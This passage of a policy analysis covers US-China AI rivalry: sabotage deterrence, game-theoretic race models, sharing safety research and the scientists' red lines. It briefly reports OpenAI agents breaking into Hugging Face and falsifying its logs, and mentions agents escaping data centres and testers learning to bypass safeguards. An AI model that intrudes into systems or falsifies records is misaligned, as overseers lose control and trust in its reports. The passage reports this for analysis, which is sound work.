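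Missiles would then be the only threat left. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a case in which a state that has started to hide its AI work is wrongly suspected of training its most advanced system in a particular data centre. Its rival can no longer break into the computers, so it must either fire missiles at the building or abandon its threat. If it fires, it risks nuclear war over a mistake. The danger would arise even if only one of several rivals lost the ability to use cyberattacks, because that rival might see missiles as its only way to survive.

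Hendrycks and colleagues want states not to harden their AI projects too much against sabotage. That may be difficult, since developers also need good cyber defences to keep out criminals and terrorists. If AI becomes very good at repairing software, a company that only wants to protect itself from thieves could end up with a data centre that no foreign government can break into. Some of MAIM's critics would welcome better protection. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Under MAIM, a rival could see some of these measures as the start of a bid for dominance.

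Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject deterrence, which they think could slow AI development and give people time to make AI safer, but only until better algorithms and chips make huge data centres unnecessary. They also note that states might train AI systems to defeat a powerful adversary, which could make those systems more inclined to seek power. They cannot say whether MAIM or an unrestricted race would be more likely to lead to nuclear war.

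### Whether holding back would pay

Rehman and colleagues argue that even a credible threat of sabotage might not deter any state, because a state would lose its AI programme whether it stopped voluntarily or continued and was sabotaged. Abecassis similarly thought that sabotage would do too little harm to stop a determined state.

Suppose an AI programme is worth 10 to a state, and sabotage would have a 70 percent chance of success. If the state stops, it gets nothing. If it continues, it has a 30 percent chance of keeping the programme, for an expected value of 3. It should continue, unless the sabotage would also damage something else it values.

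Hendrycks and Khoja would aim the threat only at especially risky methods, such as recursion. In the example, if the state could give up recursion and keep a slower programme worth 6, it would do better to hold back, since 6 is more than 3. It would also gain if its rival gave up the same methods. This reply is convincing if the rival can tell the slower programme from the forbidden one. If it cannot, it may attack the slower programme too, and the state would gain little by holding back.

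### A model in which the danger does not deter

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that, without sabotage, the prospect of a catastrophe would not be enough to stop states from racing. Tan explains why by comparing an AGI race with a nuclear standoff.

In the nuclear case, a state is considering a first strike:

- V is what the state would gain if the strike succeeded.
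- π is the probability of success, which means destroying the enemy's arsenal before the enemy can retaliate.
- D is the damage the state would suffer if the strike failed.
- I is the cost of carrying out the strike.

On average, a strike is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I. Waiting is worth 0, because peace continues. The state is indifferent when the two are equal, which gives the threshold

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

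A more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. If I = 1, π = 0.5 and D = 10, the threshold is (1 + 5) / 0.5 = 12, so the state strikes only if it would gain more than 12. If D rises to 100, the threshold rises to (1 + 50) / 0.5 = 102.

In the AGI race, V is the value of AGI, π is the probability that it is safe, D is the harm each state suffers if it is not, and I is the cost to the state that deploys it. If the winner takes everything, deploying AGI first is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I, the same as a first strike. Waiting is worth −(1 − π)D, rather than 0 as it was for the first strike, because in Tan's model the rival deploys its own AGI, and if that AGI is unsafe, the state that waited suffers the same harm.

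When the two are equal, (1 − π)D cancels from both sides, so the threshold is I / π, or 2 in the example, however large D is.

| With I = 1 and π = 0.5 | D = 10 | D = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear first strike pays if V is above | 12 | 102 |
| Deploying AGI is better than letting the rival do it if V is above | 2 | 2 |
| Deploying AGI is better than nobody deploying it if V is above | 12 | 102 |

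If AGI is worth 8 and D is 10, a state that deploys it gets 4 − 5 − 1 = −2 on average. A state that waits for its rival to deploy gets −5. So each state deploys, although both would be better off if neither did. If D is 100, the figures are −47 and −50, and deploying is still better by 3. Tan calls the range of AGI values in which this happens the "suicide region". It runs from 2 to 12 when D is 10, and from 2 to 102 when D is 100.

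### What the result depends on

The most important assumption is that the rival will deploy AGI if the state does not. If the state were instead sure that its rival would hold back, it would wait, because deploying is worth −2 and waiting is worth 0. The two states are therefore in a Stag Hunt within the suicide region. Above that region, where AGI is worth more than 12, even a state that trusted its rival would deploy.

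In other models, restraint is more feasible. According to Tan, RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* finds that states can cooperate stably if the harm from losing control of AGI outweighs the advantage of being first. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) also concludes that shared risks could create the conditions for cooperation. Tan attributes the difference from the RAND model to timing. States in the RAND model can still choose whether to race, whereas those in Tan's model are already racing and each expects the other to continue.

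The result also depends on how much the loser gets. If the loser received a quarter of AGI's value, the threshold in the example would rise from 2 to 4. If the winner and the loser shared the value equally, neither would gain by deploying first. Tan therefore suggests a treaty under which the winner shares its gains. The winner would have to keep that promise after becoming much stronger than everyone else, the same difficulty Patell and Guest found with promises of restraint.

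Tan also assumes that both states are equally careful and would suffer equally from a catastrophe. If a state believed that its own AGI had a 60 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 50 percent, with D at 10 it would deploy AGI for any gain. Fear of a catastrophe would make it race harder. A state that thought its rival was more careful would have a reason to wait.

Finally, nobody in the model can stop or punish the state that deploys first. Tan shows that a penalty that only that state pays would restore the effect of D. In the example, a penalty of 10 for deploying unsafe AGI would raise the threshold from 2 to 12. The penalty Tan has in mind is a deposit that a developer would lose if it deployed AGI without a safety certificate.

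Tan's model does not include sabotage, but its equations suggest why a state might resort to it. When D is 10, a state that waits for its rival to deploy loses 5 on average, so it would accept a loss of up to 5 to make sure that nobody deployed AGI. When D is 100, it would accept a loss of up to 50. Although the greater danger does not restrain the leader, it gives the other state a stronger reason to stop the leader. This makes a threat of sabotage easier to believe, but it would also make the state more willing to go to war.

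Even if governments solved Arnold's problem of observation, better information could also have mixed effects. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm both sides while AGI is far off, since neither has to fear a surprise. But a state that learned its rival was about to build AGI might rush out an unsafe system of its own.

### When states attack first

War harms both sides, so in principle they should be able to reach a deal instead. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney gives the example of a strong country with an 80 percent chance of defeating a weak one. Both would be better off if the weak country handed over 80 percent of what the winner could expect to gain. Such bargains fail when the two sides have different information about their strength, or when one cannot trust the other to keep its word. AI makes both problems worse, since its capabilities are hard to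 measure and a state that gained a decisive lead could ignore its earlier promises.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examined three scenarios in which states might go to war over AGI. It concluded that war was unlikely in absolute terms, and that a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. A retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusions.

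According to the newsletter Import AI, the retitled paper identifies four things that matter most:

- how the balance of power is likely to shift
- how well an attack would work
- how much it would cost
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable

An attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they think the change will be fast and whoever is first will stay ahead. Governments will take MAIM's threats of sabotage seriously only if they hold much the same beliefs, but those beliefs may also lead them to decide that sabotage is not enough.

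The finding about monopolies raises another difficulty for MAIM, which is mainly meant to let a state that has fallen behind stop the leader. An article in Lawfare notes that a country with AGI might attack before its rivals could develop AGI too, since it could expect to win. If that country had built up the means of sabotage that MAIM requires, it could use them to keep its rivals from catching up.

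The main deterrent to such an attack is that the rivals may have nuclear weapons. Delaney thinks even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable them all. States can keep the computers that control nuclear weapons off outside networks, and an attack with miniature drones would probably leave dozens of warheads usable. If he is right, a nuclear power that falls behind is in less danger and has less reason to sabotage the leader.

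Hendrycks and Khoja worry more about states that fall behind. They suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting rival projects or stealing their best models. On this view, a state that can still sabotage its rivals' projects has less reason to start a war, so efforts to make sabotage impossible could be dangerous.

### What would favour each side

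No state is publicly known to have sabotaged another's attempt to build superintelligence, so the debate rests mostly on models and historical comparisons.

| Condition | What would favour MAIM | What would favour its critics |
|---|---|---|
| The forbidden act is visible | Spies repeatedly judge a rival's progress correctly before the rival publishes its results | Another surprise like DeepSeek's, or an attack on a data centre that turns out to be harmless |
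| The threat is credible | A government announces a threshold, and a rival changes its project to stay below it | A state crosses an announced threshold and nobody responds |
| The sabotage does enough | A cyberattack delays a large project by many months and does not lead to a wider conflict | The project recovers within weeks, or AI makes such attacks nearly impossible |
| Holding back pays | States that give up recursion can run their other AI projects undisturbed | States hide or fortify their data centres, or suffer sabotage although they held back |

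An accident could also test Tan's model, which predicts that a limited disaster will not slow a race unless it changes what the winner gains or the penalties an unsafe developer faces. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the United States and China agreed on an incident channel but not on any limit to development. That fits the prediction, but the break-in was far from a disaster. The model would look wrong if a much worse accident led both countries to slow down without agreeing on penalties or on sharing the gains.

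Successful deterrence will be hard to recognise. A government that secretly sabotages a project is unlikely to announce it. And if a threat deters a rival from starting a forbidden project, outsiders may conclude that the rival never wanted to start one.

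## Whether American and Chinese researchers can share safety work without arming a rival

If an American laboratory found a reliable way to make AI agents follow instructions, sharing it with Chinese developers could make Americans safer, because an agent that escaped from a Chinese data centre could attack a hospital in Ohio. But the Chinese army, which may so far have been reluctant to trust AI agents, would then also have agents that follow orders. The same finding can make an accident less likely and strengthen a rival. People who want more exchange disagree with people who want less about how often this happens and whether anyone can tell in advance.

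At least one method from safety research has also made AI more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. Researchers developed the method partly to make AI do what people want, but it also helped turn raw language models into products that hundreds of millions of people use.

### Four questions about a joint project

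Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, suggest judging each area of research separately. They ask four questions about it:

1. Could the work make the most advanced AI more capable, whoever builds it?
2. Could it help the rival catch up or pull ahead?
3. Would it reveal other secrets, such as the weak points of a power grid?
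4. Would it give a dishonest partner a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software?

They applied the questions to four areas and rated each risk.

| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Help to the rival | Other secrets | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Standards and protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
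| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

They conclude that the first two areas are easier for rivals to work on together, but they do not advise against the other two.

Verification is well suited to shared research because it confirms claims already made. If China declares that a training run used a certain amount of compute, the United States can use a verification method to check the declaration without anyone learning how to build a better model. Building the verification tools together does carry risks. Engineers who design a monitoring device for a chip may need to know how the chip works, and whoever writes the checking software could leave a hidden way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest using devices that do not depend on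 the chip's design, publishing the software, and rewarding anyone who finds a flaw in it.

The two countries also have a good reason to develop these methods together, since neither would trust a device the other had designed alone. American and Soviet scientists faced the same problem with nuclear tests. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country set off an explosion at its own test site while the other's scientists measured it. This helped the two governments agree on how to check compliance with a treaty that limited the size of such tests.

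Standards carry even less risk because they mostly record what both sides already know. The two countries could agree on what counts as an AI incident or when a developer should test a model. They could start from the voluntary safety commitments that Western and Chinese companies have already signed. The trouble is political, because states try to get their own companies' methods adopted. Bucknall and colleagues note that China has used international telecommunications standards to the advantage of Chinese companies, but regard this as the exception.

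Whether researchers can safely share an evaluation depends mostly on what it tests. They can safely compare methods for testing whether a chatbot gives biased answers. But a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon is itself dangerous, because specialists have to write down what a weapon-maker would need to know. A good test also gives a developer who wants the dangerous ability a score to aim for.

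The riskiest projects give a partner access to a model or to the computers it runs on. The American and British safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 together before its release in 2024, but their countries are allies. Bucknall and colleagues rate the chance to do harm in such tests as minimal to moderate, partly because a rival would be unlikely to misuse its access unnoticed. That rating seems too low, because a Chinese tester who learned how to get past an American model's safeguards could behave perfectly during the test and use the knowledge a year later.

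A sealed computing environment could reduce this risk. The developer would put in the model, the tester would put in the questions, and only the score would come out. Early versions seem to keep the test questions private, but a rival would need much better evidence before putting its best model into one.

The ratings are the researchers' judgements rather than measurements, and none of the 22 authors lists a Chinese affiliation. Officials in Beijing might have different worries, such as what foreign inspectors would learn about China's chips. The paper assesses only the risks of cooperation in each area, not the benefits. It also does not rate research on making AI obey people, where safety and military usefulness are hardest to separate.

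### What a security official would keep secret

Several years ago, researchers found that language models did much better on many tasks when told to think step by step. Bucknall and colleagues use this to show why evaluators' methods can be sensitive to share. A tester who leaves out such an instruction will underestimate what a model can do, but anyone who wants a more capable model can use the same instruction.

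Suppose American government testers discovered an instruction that raised a model's success rate at breaking into well-defended networks from 5 to 50 percent. They would need it for their tests, or they might pass a dangerous model as safe. But it would fit in one email and might work just as well on a Chinese model. If they shared it with Chinese researchers to improve safety, a Chinese hacking unit could be using it the same afternoon and nobody could take it back, so an official would be right to refuse to share it.

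The testers could still tell their Chinese counterparts that standard tests badly underestimate what models can do, without explaining how they found out. Chinese testers would then know to test more thoroughly. This warning would reveal something about American capabilities, but much less than the instruction itself would.

The same official would also refuse to let a Chinese partner help estimate how much damage an AI system could do to American power stations, because the partner would have to learn where the stations are vulnerable.

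Research to make AI more reliable is a harder case. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international list of priorities for safety research, describes doubts about reliability and security as a leading obstacle to the use of AI agents. It presents this as a reason to do the research, since businesses would adopt agents faster if they could trust them. An American general could cite the same obstacle as a reason not to share the research with China, whose armed forces presumably have similar doubts.

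The objection that sharing safety work arms a rival is weaker for work that researchers publish anyway. A Chinese engineer can read an American paper the day it appears, so a ban on joint projects mainly prevents conversations, corrections and early looks at unfinished work. Those can matter, but a government that wanted to keep a method from China would also have to stop its own researchers from publishing it.

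Existing rules give officials little help with these distinctions. Universities check whether a foreign partner is on a sanctions list or has military ties, and some consult lists of controlled goods. Bucknall and colleagues point out that few of these tools address the specific technology involved. An official who cannot reliably tell a harmless test from a dangerous one may refuse both to be safe.

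### The Singapore Consensus

Scientists, companies and officials met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on what safety researchers should work on. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the outcome in July as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. A similar number from 11 countries attended an earlier meeting in April 2025, according to The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems*.

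The contributors included people from these institutions:

| | Chinese | American |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Universities and institutes | Tsinghua, Fudan and Zhejiang universities, Shanghai AI Lab | Harvard, UC Berkeley, Brookings |
| Government | The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry | None listed |

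Staff of British, Japanese, South Korean and EU government bodies also took part, but American officials did not. This makes it harder to treat the document as a sign of what Washington would accept.

The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, argues that research on managing AI's risks often benefits every country and that competitors lose little by sharing it, at least when it doesn't involve sensitive intellectual property. It cites a paper by Bucknall and colleagues for this, but the two papers are not independent, because Bengio is an author of both and Bucknall contributed to the Consensus.

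They want companies and countries to share information and research, and they give some idea of what this could include:

- reports of serious cyber incidents that involve AI
- filters that keep weapons-related content and child abuse material out of training data
- clear limits on the risks that developers may take, including red lines for loss of control
- worldwide screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which somebody could use to make a pathogen

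Most of these would do well on the four questions. The filter for weapons-related content is less straightforward, because anyone who reads a precise list of what to remove also learns what to look for. Two governments could agree to remove such content and each build their own filter.

Standards may be useful even if they are safe to share only because they contain nothing new. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods. If so, getting every developer to use a known method might prevent more harm than a new discovery would.

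Their section on open models, which anyone can download and modify, gives Americans a selfish reason to help Chinese developers. They estimate that such models are 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced ones, depending on the ability. Chinese companies release many of the best open models. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, mention an evaluation that found one of them, Kimi K2.5, less reliable than American models at refusing requests for help making biological weapons. An American method that made Kimi refuse more often would protect people in both countries and would be of little use to the Chinese army.

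Supporters of sharing AI safety research often compare it to aviation safety. Boeing and Airbus compete for the same orders, but both suffer if passengers are afraid to fly, so manufacturers and governments share safety information. When a Chinese airliner crashed in 2022, American investigators helped to read its flight recorders because the plane was a Boeing. Three years later China had still not published a final report, so even in aviation cooperation has limits. Sharing AI safety work is also riskier than the comparison suggests, because a fix for a disobedient AI agent might help a rival's air force much more than a fix for a faulty rudder would.

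### The scientists' dialogues and their red lines

Scientists from both countries have also been meeting in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yoshua Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University started the series in Oxford in October 2023, and it continued in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, as a signatory of the Beijing and Venice statements.

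The Beijing meeting in March 2024 produced the best-known result. As *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) recounts, the participants wanted to prohibit the development of AI systems that could do any of the following:

- copy or improve themselves autonomously
- seek power
- deceive the people who made them
- help to build weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks

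Participants at the September meeting in Venice turned to enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) called for independent audits, emergency plans, and research on how to verify safety claims. Developers would have to show their own governments that a system would not cross the red lines. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* quotes a passage suggesting that states could make access to their markets depend on compliance with global standards.

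Companies have not kept to the red lines. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face and falsified its logs arguably crossed two of the five.

At the fifth dialogue, held at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, participants warned that, on current trends, non-state groups with limited technical skills could master some of states' cyberattack methods within a year. They asked countries to work together against such attacks and against the misuse of biology, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). This warning is about criminals and terrorists misusing AI, whereas the Beijing red lines were mostly about what AI might do by itself. Rival governments probably find misuse easier to discuss, because neither has to admit that its own companies are building something dangerous.

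The effect of these meetings on governments is hard to trace. The scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials on the second day in Beijing, and the officials were enthusiastic, according to the 2024 account. Neither government has adopted the list.

Since 2019, experts have discussed AI and national security in a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. It is a Track 2 dialogue, meaning that the participants do not speak for their governments. MacCarthy and Schonander write that these talks helped prepare the official meeting in Geneva in May 2024. The unofficial talks have outlasted the official dialogue.

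The Brookings talks also led to a 2026 report on the risks from non-state groups. Four months after the London meeting's warning about these groups, Bessent included them in his list of topics for the official dialogue with China. This may show that officials listen to the scientists. But Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed both governments that spring, and the governments might have chosen the topic anyway.

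### How much the two countries still work together

The best data on joint research cover AI as a whole. Gallo and colleagues found that American and Chinese researchers were drifting apart. They could not simply count joint papers, because countries that publish a lot will also publish a lot together.

In 2021 French researchers wrote 198 AI papers with Italians and only 52 with Tunisians. But those 52 papers made up almost 15 percent of Tunisia's international collaborations, while the 198 made up about 5 percent of Italy's. Counting papers alone therefore understates how much France matters to Tunisian researchers.

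To correct for size, Gallo and colleagues built random versions of the worldwide network for each year. These kept each country's total number of collaborations and partners about the same but mixed up who worked with whom. They then compared how many papers each pair of countries actually wrote together with the number in the random versions. They called a tie significant if the real number was more than two standard deviations higher, averaged over 2017 to 2021. They also compared how often countries cited each other.

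By this measure, the United States had significant ties with 46 countries and China with 17, but they had none with each other. The number of papers they wrote together had grown since 2000, but more slowly than chance would predict, and the same was true of citations.

More encouragingly, Bucknall and colleagues report that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers in AI safety, and has remained so. Both findings can be true, because two countries can write fewer papers together than chance would predict and still be each other's largest partner. American researchers write a large majority of their safety papers without a foreign co-author, so losing Chinese co-authors would not end American safety research.

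Some of the gap may come from fear of prosecution. Between 2018 and 2022 the US Justice Department's China Initiative, which targeted spying and the theft of trade secrets, also investigated Chinese researchers at American universities. Critics said it treated ordinary scientific contacts as suspicious. Gallo and colleagues mention the programme but did not measure its effect. The two countries had been drifting apart since the 2000s, so the programme cannot have started the trend, though it may have made it worse. The collaboration data end in 2021, before the programme closed and the United States introduced its broad controls on advanced chips in October 2022.

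Other restrictions make joint work harder. A 2020 presidential order bars entry to the United States for Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that the United States links to China's military programme. When the two governments renewed their agreement on scientific cooperation in December 2024, they limited it to basic research, which narrows what official money can support. Since April 2025 a Justice Department rule has restricted transfers of large sets of Americans' sensitive personal data to China. The rule could restrict a joint study of how chatbots affect mental health, one of the Singapore priorities, if the study used health records.

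American sanctions also led NeurIPS 2026, one of the main AI conferences, to refuse papers and peer reviews from certain Chinese scholars, according to *Chinese groups push for neutral global AI governance*, a report from the trade site CoinGeek. Several Chinese science organisations then stayed away. Weeks later, 16 Chinese scientific societies started an initiative on AI governance and denounced "academic barriers".

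Researchers still use each other's models. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that scientists in the two countries work with Chinese open models at broadly similar rates. Researchers at American companies also use them, although American patents hardly ever mention them. This helps safety work because an American can download and test a Chinese model without China's permission or a Chinese partner. Chinese researchers cannot do the same with the leading closed American models.

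### What Bessent could exchange

Bessent expects to exchange best practices with China for testing models, but these may not all be safe to share. The table applies the four questions to six examples.

| What the United States might share | Would it pass? |
|---|---|
| At which stages a developer should test a model | Yes, this is a standard |
| How to check that a model has not seen the test questions during training | Yes, it makes scores more honest on both sides |
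| How to notice that a model knows it is being tested | Probably, though a developer could misuse it to train a model that hides this better |
| Questions that test for knowledge of biological weapons | No, the questions are sensitive themselves |
| Instructions and tools that bring out a model's full hacking ability | No, they would improve the rival's models as well |
| Direct access to an unreleased model | No, unless both sides trust a sealed environment |

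The first two would be worth having. If Chinese and American testers checked for the same mistakes, each could take the other's published results more seriously. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, suggests that scientists from both countries also work out what evidence a developer should provide before releasing a system, and how outsiders could check it without seeing model weights or trade secrets. Dong admits that the subject would still be political, because people would still disagree about where to draw the red lines.

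Bessent has sometimes described the plan as an exchange, but in May he spoke of putting American best practices and values into AI and then rolling "those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He also doubted that the two countries would be talking if China were ahead. China is unlikely to accept finished American rules, since it objects that a few rich states write the rules for everyone. It may be more willing to compare American rules with its own, which have covered generative AI since 2023.

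The two governments would also need people who can do the comparing. The obvious American partner is CAISI, the US government's testing centre, despite its troubles in 2026. China has CnAISDA, a network of safety institutions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the Chinese government backed CnAISDA mainly to gain a part in international discussions, and that the network's safety work could conflict with Beijing's wish for faster AI development. Carnegie also listed obstacles to American contact with CnAISDA, including hawkish attitudes in both countries and the Trump administration's preference for talking about AI's opportunities.

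A session on testing could start from the Singapore Consensus, whose companion report on AI agents compares rules and guidance from the United States, China, Singapore and the EU. Chinese officials could consult CAICT about it, since CAICT helped to write the Consensus, while American officials would have to consult the companies they are supposed to be testing, or academics.

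## Whether a lead is decisive and whether China is racing for one

The choice between racing and cooperating depends heavily on two questions of fact. If the first state to build AGI could dominate the others, holding back would be dangerous. If it could not, or if China is not trying to build AGI first, the United States has much less reason to hurry.

### How a small lead could grow

A lead of a few months is rarely decisive in other technologies. AI may be different because AI systems could take over AI research, a process called an intelligence recursion. Rendall and colleagues add that AI could improve chips and help factories make more of them. More than half of the experts in the 2023 survey gave at least even odds that, within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks, technology would be advancing more than ten times as fast as before.

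Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes two ways a state could turn a lead in AGI into power. It could invent a "wonder weapon" that disables an enemy's defences and command systems, or its economy could grow so fast that the balance of power shifts in its favour.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in AI capability would be decisive. They suggest that a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. Suppose a lead becomes decisive at 15 levels, ordinary progress is one level a month, and country A is four months ahead of country B. If A's AI systems then speed up its progress to five levels a month while B continues at one, the gap grows by four levels a month and becomes decisive in less than three months. But if B steals A's best model after two months, the gap falls from 12 levels to zero.

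So a small lead can become decisive, but only if research really does accelerate and the leader can keep its work to itself.

### How far behind China is

The four-month lead in the example is close to recent estimates.

| Estimate from 2026 | Gap | What it does not measure |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, a research institute | Open models are about four months behind closed ones | The gap between the two countries, since some open models are American and some Chinese models are closed |
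| UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models | Two Chinese models are four to seven months behind on cyber tasks | Other abilities, such as AI research, and other Chinese models |
| Singapore Consensus | Open models are 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced ones, depending on the ability | The gap between the two countries, as with Epoch AI's estimate |

None of these estimates can show how good companies' unreleased models are. American companies may be further ahead than their products suggest, and Chinese companies may be holding models back too.

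The estimates also compare models at a single point in time, but open models improve after release. Jin and colleagues found that versions outside developers had adapted repeatedly matched or beat the originals on standard tests, though the advantage shrank for larger models.

Of the things that a gap in months leaves out, computing power matters most to the argument about accelerating research. If two countries have equally good models, but one can run a million copies as researchers and the other only 50,000, the first country's research will progress faster. The United States has most of the world's AI chips, so the gap in months probably understates its advantage if AI takes over AI research.

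### Whether the leader could keep its lead and use it

A country that is behind can copy a better model by training its own on that model's answers, a method called distillation that requires only ordinary paid access. It can also steal the model itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that AI companies were generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of cybersecurity. Only level 5 can withstand a determined attack by a well-resourced state, and they did not expect a few months of quick fixes to bring companies to level 4 or 5.

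Theft makes a long lead less likely but does not rule it out. The thief gets the model only as it was on the day of the theft and needs enough chips and skilled staff to use it. AI may also become good enough at fixing security flaws in software to keep thieves out. A leader that improved its security just before research accelerated could still gain a long lead.

A fast-moving leader also has to keep control of its own systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that an explosion in AI capability would make this harder, and if nobody controls the AI, no state gains an advantage from it.

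Even a state that kept its lead would have to turn ideas into military strength. The political scientist James Fearon discusses this problem in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). If an AI system worked out how to make swarms of drones fight superbly, people would still have to build the factories, settle thousands of small design questions and teach an army to use the drones. The departments and companies involved would also have conflicting aims, which intelligence alone would not resolve. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who concluded from earlier general-purpose technologies that AI was unlikely to bring military dominance quickly.

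This argument is weaker if AI can also run the factories. But robots have improved more slowly than chatbots, and a rival would probably notice a vast new drone industry before it was finished.

### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter

Fearon's main argument is that a nuclear-armed state would be very hard to conquer, however good its enemy's AI was. Nuclear weapons let a country destroy an attacker's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it fairly safe from invasion by far stronger countries, and an AI-driven economic boom in the United States would not change that.

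To escape this threat, the leader would need to destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons at once or build an almost perfect defence against them.

Destroying all of an enemy's nuclear weapons is harder than it may seem. Suppose a state has hidden 200 nuclear weapons, and its enemy has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 200 is only 13 percent, and on average two survive. If the chance for each weapon rises to 99.9 percent, the chance of destroying them all is 82 percent, which still leaves nearly one chance in five that at least one survives and could destroy a city. The attacker would not know which figure was right, because nobody can rehearse such an attack.

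The defender could also make the task harder:

- It could use decoys and move its weapons at random. Even a superintelligence could not know the result of a coin toss that had not happened yet.
- It could disconnect its command systems from outside networks and send orders in codes printed on paper.
- If AI made submarines easy to find at sea, it could put them in a large lake on its own territory, such as Lake Superior or China's Lake Qinghai.
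- If missile defences became nearly perfect, it could smuggle small nuclear bombs into the enemy's country, as criminals smuggle drugs.

Some of these measures, such as hiding bombs in foreign cities, could cause a disaster through an accident or a misunderstanding, and Fearon accepts that states might make the world more dangerous while restoring their deterrents. The measures would also take time. Fearon stresses the delay between an attacker's idea and its use, but defenders face delays too. Although China could disconnect a computer in a day, a new submarine takes years. His argument is therefore stronger if AI progresses over years than if a state gains a huge lead within months.

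Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, but he considers such powers fanciful. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They also cite a 2026 paper by Kobi Hackenburg and others, which found that AI systems were more persuasive than human experts, though that is still far from being able to make a president surrender.

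Fearon also does not claim that AGI would leave the balance of power unchanged. For instance, a state with better targeting might win a limited war over Taiwan. Delaney considers a broader kind of defeat, in which the Communist Party loses power or China ceases to be a great power. China could lose that status without losing territory if other countries came to depend on American AI for their medicines, banking and defence. Nuclear weapons would not prevent that, and they do not protect countries that lack them.

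An article in Lawfare argues that the race has no end point, because the rival can continue its own programme unless the leader attacks it. A lead would therefore be decisive only if the leader was willing to use it, possibly against a country that had not attacked anyone.

On the evidence so far, a few months' lead would probably not let either the United States or China dominate the other. But leaders may not believe this. Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, warns that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike were impossible. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) expect AI to reshape the balance of power among nations. A government that hears this from a leading developer may prepare for a rival's lead to be decisive.

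### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China was not racing to AGI. They wrote that most of its influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close and thought current methods would probably not be enough to reach it. The leadership had not made AGI a national target, and there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. Beijing wanted AI to spread through the economy and help the country move beyond cheap exports. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 fits this description. The plan's best-known target, more than 70 percent penetration of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, concerns how widely AI is used, not how advanced it is.

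In a paper called *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh found that neither Chinese rhetoric nor the public evidence on investment supported the idea of a race to superintelligence. In a passage quoted by *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he says the real race is between companies, most of them based in the United States.

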